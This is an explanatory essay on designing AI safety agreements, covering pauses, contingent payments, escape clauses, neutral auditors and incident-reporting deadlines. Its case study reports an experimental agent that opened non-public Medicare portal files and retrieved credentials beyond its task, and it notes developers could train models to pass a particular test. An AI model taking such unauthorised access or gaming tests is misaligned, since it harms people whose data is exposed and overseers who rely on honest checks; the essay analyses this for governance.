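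The 2014 statement covered threat information, not output or business plans, so it doesn't settle whether rivals may jointly slow down by agreeing on release dates or capability limits. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff wouldn't settle this either, since it would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowing needs special protection.

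Competition law therefore gives companies little reason to withhold information about a flaw, though it is a real obstacle to a private agreement to slow down. Companies that want such an agreement can take a specific proposal to the Justice Department, whose acting antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. They can also ask for a law that imposes the same limit on everyone, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. A company doesn't need permission to pause on its own, but it has to be able to afford to.

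### Share sales, investors and release dates

A pause costs a company the most just before it sells shares to the public. Suppose a company is about to sell a tenth of itself at a total value of $500 billion. If news of a two-month pause cut that value by 5%, the company would raise $2.5 billion less, in addition to losing sales during the pause. If it paused three months after the share sale instead, it would already have raised the full $50 billion.

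In early November Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what could have been the largest share offering ever. METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress came out on 5 November. The report was bad news for anyone who wanted the company to slow down, but it may have pleased buyers of its shares. Its publication just before the planned sale is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept a loss for the sake of openness.

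The directors of a public company have to justify a pause to outside shareholders, and Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. A pause that applied to every competitor would be easier to defend than one that sent customers to a rival. Some investors might support a pause because they would lose money in a serious accident, especially if evaluators had found a specific problem.

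Faster progress also means that companies give up more with each week they wait. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, it would lose as much progress in a two-month pause as it would have lost in a four-month pause then. There may also never be a convenient time to pause, since The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October.

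Release dates also affect what kind of pause each company will accept. Suppose company A has a model ready today and company B will have one in 45 days. If they pause only releases for 60 days, both launch on day 60, so A loses its 45-day lead and B launches 15 days later than planned. If they pause only training for 60 days, A launches today and B launches in 105 days. A will prefer a pause on training and B will prefer a pause on releases, so they have to agree on what the pause covers before they can agree on its length.

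## Writing terms that survive haste and missing information

Negotiators who must sign before a launch, a summit or a legal deadline often don't yet know how dangerous a model is or what a safeguard will cost. They can sign with these questions open if they agree on who will answer each one, by when, and which rules apply until then.

### A short interim deal

If time is the main problem, the two sides can sign simple terms that last a few months and keep negotiating. In the example of twenty more days of testing, each week of talks cost them a combined $7.5 million, mostly because the developer was holding back its launch. If they need three more weeks to agree on a scheme for all future models, they could sign today for this one model, start the test at once, and save up to $22.5 million.

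Parties that sign an interim agreement have to negotiate twice, and the side that prefers the interim terms has little reason to finish the second round. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years while they worked on a fuller treaty. The freeze expired in 1977 before they had agreed on one, and both governments said they would keep to the old limits for the time being. Those limits didn't cover the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries had added thousands of warheads since 1972. An interim pause on releasing AI models could fail in a similar way if companies kept training stronger models for internal use.

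### Payments and duties that depend on a test

Sometimes the two sides can't agree because they expect different test results. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $50 million. It is worth $100 million to the regulator if the model has a certain dangerous flaw, and nothing if it doesn't. The developer puts the chance of the flaw at 5%, and the regulator at 40%. Even by the regulator's estimate, the safeguard is worth only $40 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the two sides can't reach a deal that requires the developer to install it regardless of the test result.

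The two sides can reach a deal if the developer installs it only when a test finds the flaw. With a reliable test, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million on average, and the regulator expects a benefit of $40 million. If the regulator offers $10 million in return, both sides expect to gain. The offer also screens developers, because one that privately puts the chance of a flaw above 20% would expect to pay more than $10 million and would refuse.

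The two sides have to choose the test before anyone knows the result, which takes time they may not have. They also have to stop each other from influencing it, since a developer could train the model to pass that particular test and a regulator could pick a harsher one after signing. They should therefore write down who runs the test, on which version of the model, and who chooses a replacement when the test becomes outdated. Contingent payments are least reliable for the worst outcomes, because a company that has caused a disaster may be unable to pay.

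### Duties that arrive in stages

Two sides that don't trust each other enough for a strict agreement can start with a looser one and add duties later. They then have to decide what triggers the next stage. If each new stage needs fresh consent, either side can stop at the first. If the stages follow automatically, a side that fears the last one may refuse the first, much as David Sacks opposed voluntary testing because it could become mandatory. Setting fixed dates doesn't add much certainty, since lawmakers can move them. The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties less than a week before most of them were due.

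A far more ambitious staged plan comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI causing human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The coalition would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to these limits:

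- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin.
- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that would lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.

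People could keep using existing models, including some trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so they propose starting with low limits that the parties can change later. Only a few governments would need to agree to a change, which makes the limits easier to correct but gives most members little say.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty, and they propose stages partly for that reason. But going slowly conflicts with their own reasons for urgency. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the lower limit could, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. If the governments took five years to reach the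 final stage, they would need much lower limits than the draft sets.

Critics could also object to the power it gives governments to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues agree that authoritarian governments could abuse this power, but argue that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will only convince people who think superintelligence may come soon, and anyone who doubts that will worry more about the surveillance.

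The halt could last for decades. Some researchers hope a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the remaining safety research themselves, but Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy for the job. They suggest lifting the limits once safety researchers have a record of success over several years and agree that their methods work. This avoids an arbitrary date, but governments could argue for a long time about whether researchers agree. The draft would also require the United States to give up its lead and both countries to accept inspections that could expose secrets, which are hard concessions for rivals to make at any stage.

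Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments draft agreements in separate modules, settling unacceptable risks and trigger conditions in advance, so that officials can sign them quickly after a crisis instead of drafting in a panic. The modules may not fit the crisis that happens, so it would help to write them around rules that matter in almost any accident, such as whom to call and who may order a shutdown.

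### Expiry and review dates

Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that learn how an agreement divides its benefits only after it takes effect. The less they know at the start, the more they gain from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Her main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Some countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Italy, did not want to be bound forever by terms whose effects they could not foresee. The negotiators settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. Koremenos tested a related prediction on a random sample of agreements in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) and found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit an agreement's length.

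A short duration is less useful if the parties can't tell whether the agreement is working. Koremenos calls this problem noise. If a testing scheme runs for six months without an accident, the tests may have prevented one, or the developers may have been lucky.

A simple calculation, which is not from her model, shows how to choose a length. Suppose each renegotiation costs R, and the monthly loss from outdated terms starts at zero and grows by g every month. The cheapest term, in months, is:

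T = √(2R / g)

If R is $8 million and g is $250,000, the best term is 8 months. If the provisions go out of date twice as fast, the best term falls only to 5.7 months. At the original rate, a 12-month term would cost just 8% more than an 8-month one, so the exact length isn't worth a week of argument.

The choice between an expiry date and a review date matters more. At an expiry date, the terms end unless both sides agree to renew them, which favours whichever side would do better without a deal. At a review date, the terms continue unless both sides agree to change them, which favours the side that likes the current terms. A regulator that had to accept weak terms in a hurry should therefore ask for an expiry date only if the law would give it something better than those terms when the deal ends.

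### Escape clauses with a price

Even a good agreement can become too hard to keep in an emergency. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, 2001) showed that trade agreements are easier to reach and last longer when a government can temporarily break its promise if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance.

Suppose a developer has promised the regulator a 30-day test before every release. Skipping the test is usually worth $5 million to the developer. In an emergency, such as when hackers are exploiting a flaw that the new model would fix, skipping it is worth $40 million. Each skipped test costs the regulator $15 million in expected harm.

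| Fee for skipping a test | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| $2 million | Skips every test |
| $15 million | Skips only in an emergency, and the fee covers the regulator's loss |
| $60 million | Never pays, and in an emergency either loses $40 million or abandons the agreement |

If an escape clause charges the right fee, nobody has to prove that an emergency was real, because a developer without an emergency would not pay. An outsider only has to check that the developer paid, which is the main job Rosendorff and Milner give to international institutions. This makes such a clause especially useful when one side can't observe the other's circumstances.

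Setting the fee requires a rough idea of both sides' losses, and money may not be enough. Anthropic's revenue in June 2026 would have covered a $15 million fee in under three hours. For a company that rich, requiring a 60-day test of its next model might work better. A fee also can't undo a catastrophe, so some promises should have no escape clause.

A promise may mean little if its maker can use an escape clause without penalty. For example, Anthropic promised to pause only if it has a significant lead, but the company judges for itself whether it is ahead and faces no penalty if it decides that it isn't.

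### A neutral party that reports only a conclusion

A developer may refuse to show a regulator its costs or test results because they could leak to a rival. The two sides can instead let a neutral party see the data and report only whether a figure is above or below an agreed threshold. This can save deals that an ordinary mediator can't. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies when a mediator has to rely on what each side claims, but an accountant with access to the records can check those claims.

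Even one-word answers reveal information. A regulator can work out any whole number between 1 and 100 by asking seven yes-or-no questions. The developer should therefore insist on a limited list of questions, fixed before signing.

The regulator has more to fear from a neutral party that is wrong or biased. In the monitoring example, an audit that was right 80% of the time had no value. An evaluator chosen by the developer, like those now inside AI companies, may also be lenient, so both sides should choose the neutral party and share the cost. They should let it answer "could not tell", so that it doesn't have to pass or fail a model when it has seen too little. They should also let it say publicly if someone refused it access.

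### When the reporting clock starts

The less informed side also needs to hear about accidents, and several governments now set deadlines for reporting them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that developers define in advance which events count as incidents, as in civil aviation and nuclear power, and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended AI behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

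| Rules | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
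| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The AI Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay", so the exact deadlines apply to companies that follow the code. The code also requires updates while an incident is unresolved, which lets a company send a first report before it has all the facts.

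In New York, the starting point changed, at least in how politicians described it. The June 2025 text started the clock once a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. When Governor Hochul announced the compromise in December, she described the limit as 72 hours from "determining" that one had occurred. A company could spend weeks investigating between those two points, so a cautious developer would plan for the earlier one.

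### Eighty-three days in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental AI agent, which it did not plan to release, to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures and opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for this and for its response. It found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

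Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages released to parliament. In Australian time, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The agency confirmed the problem on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the event to 18 June, which gives a delay of 84 days because 18 June is the American date and the email's date is Australian.

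Whether that was late depends on when the time limit starts. The table applies three of the limits above to the email of 10 September.

| Clock starts | With 72 hours | With 5 days | With 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the event, 19 June | 80 days late | 78 days late | 68 days late |
| At discovery, 12 August | 26 days late | 24 days late | 14 days late |
| At the agency's confirmation, 15 September | 8 days early | 10 days early | 20 days early |

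OpenAI could not have met a time limit that started at the event, because it didn't know about the event for 54 days. Starting the limit at discovery is fairer, but it rewards a company for not looking. Starting it at confirmation would have excused the whole delay. If the company's own confirmation counted, the company could also put off the start by continuing to investigate.

One solution is to combine a discovery clock with a duty to look. If developers had been required to review the records of every test within 30 days and report anything suspicious within another 72 hours, the Australian government would have heard by 22 July, 50 days earlier than it did. Such reviews would be expensive. Around the end of September, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past incidents. But future reviews may be quicker. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian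 breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff.

None of the three sets of rules would clearly have covered this case. California's and New York's mostly apply only when there has been a death, an injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. The EU's apply to models that companies put on its market, and this model was internal. Even if the rules had applied, OpenAI would have reported to officials in California, New York or the EU, who had no duty to warn the Australian government.

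OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. A 72-hour limit is of little use unless the message also quickly reaches the people who can act on it.

#### What OpenAI told parliament

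On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had waited to warn people because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the incident without the email.

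Even after 29 days of investigation, the warning seems to have been wrong on an important point. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, meaning passwords or similar keys. But according to IT-Online's account of the company's later statement, the agent did retrieve credentials. This supports sending a quick first notice and correcting it later.

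Quick notices bring more false alarms. OpenAI had already warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and with a lower threshold it would have had to warn more. An agency that checks its inbox once a day could easily miss the serious cases among these warnings.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify Australia within days. The companies acknowledged that notification was still voluntary, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Mandatory reporting is easy for them to support until a government proposes a time limit and a penalty.

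On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. But the review only asked officials to "consider" time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) found no reporting rule or start date in the review. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That would make early reporting less risky for developers, but the law should not let a company escape responsibility for an incident just by reporting it.

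### Questions to ask about a signed text

- What applies if the parties never settle the open points, and which side would be happy with that?
- Can a party delay a time limit by not looking for problems or by not finishing an investigation?
- Does a warning go to a named office with someone on duty, and must that office pass it on to whoever was harmed?
- Who runs each test, on which version of the model, and who can replace the test?
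- What does it cost to use an escape clause, and can the other side see that the cost was paid?
- Who chose the neutral party, who pays it, and can it report that someone refused it access?
- Which promises use words such as "consider" or "should", and how would anyone know if a party did nothing?
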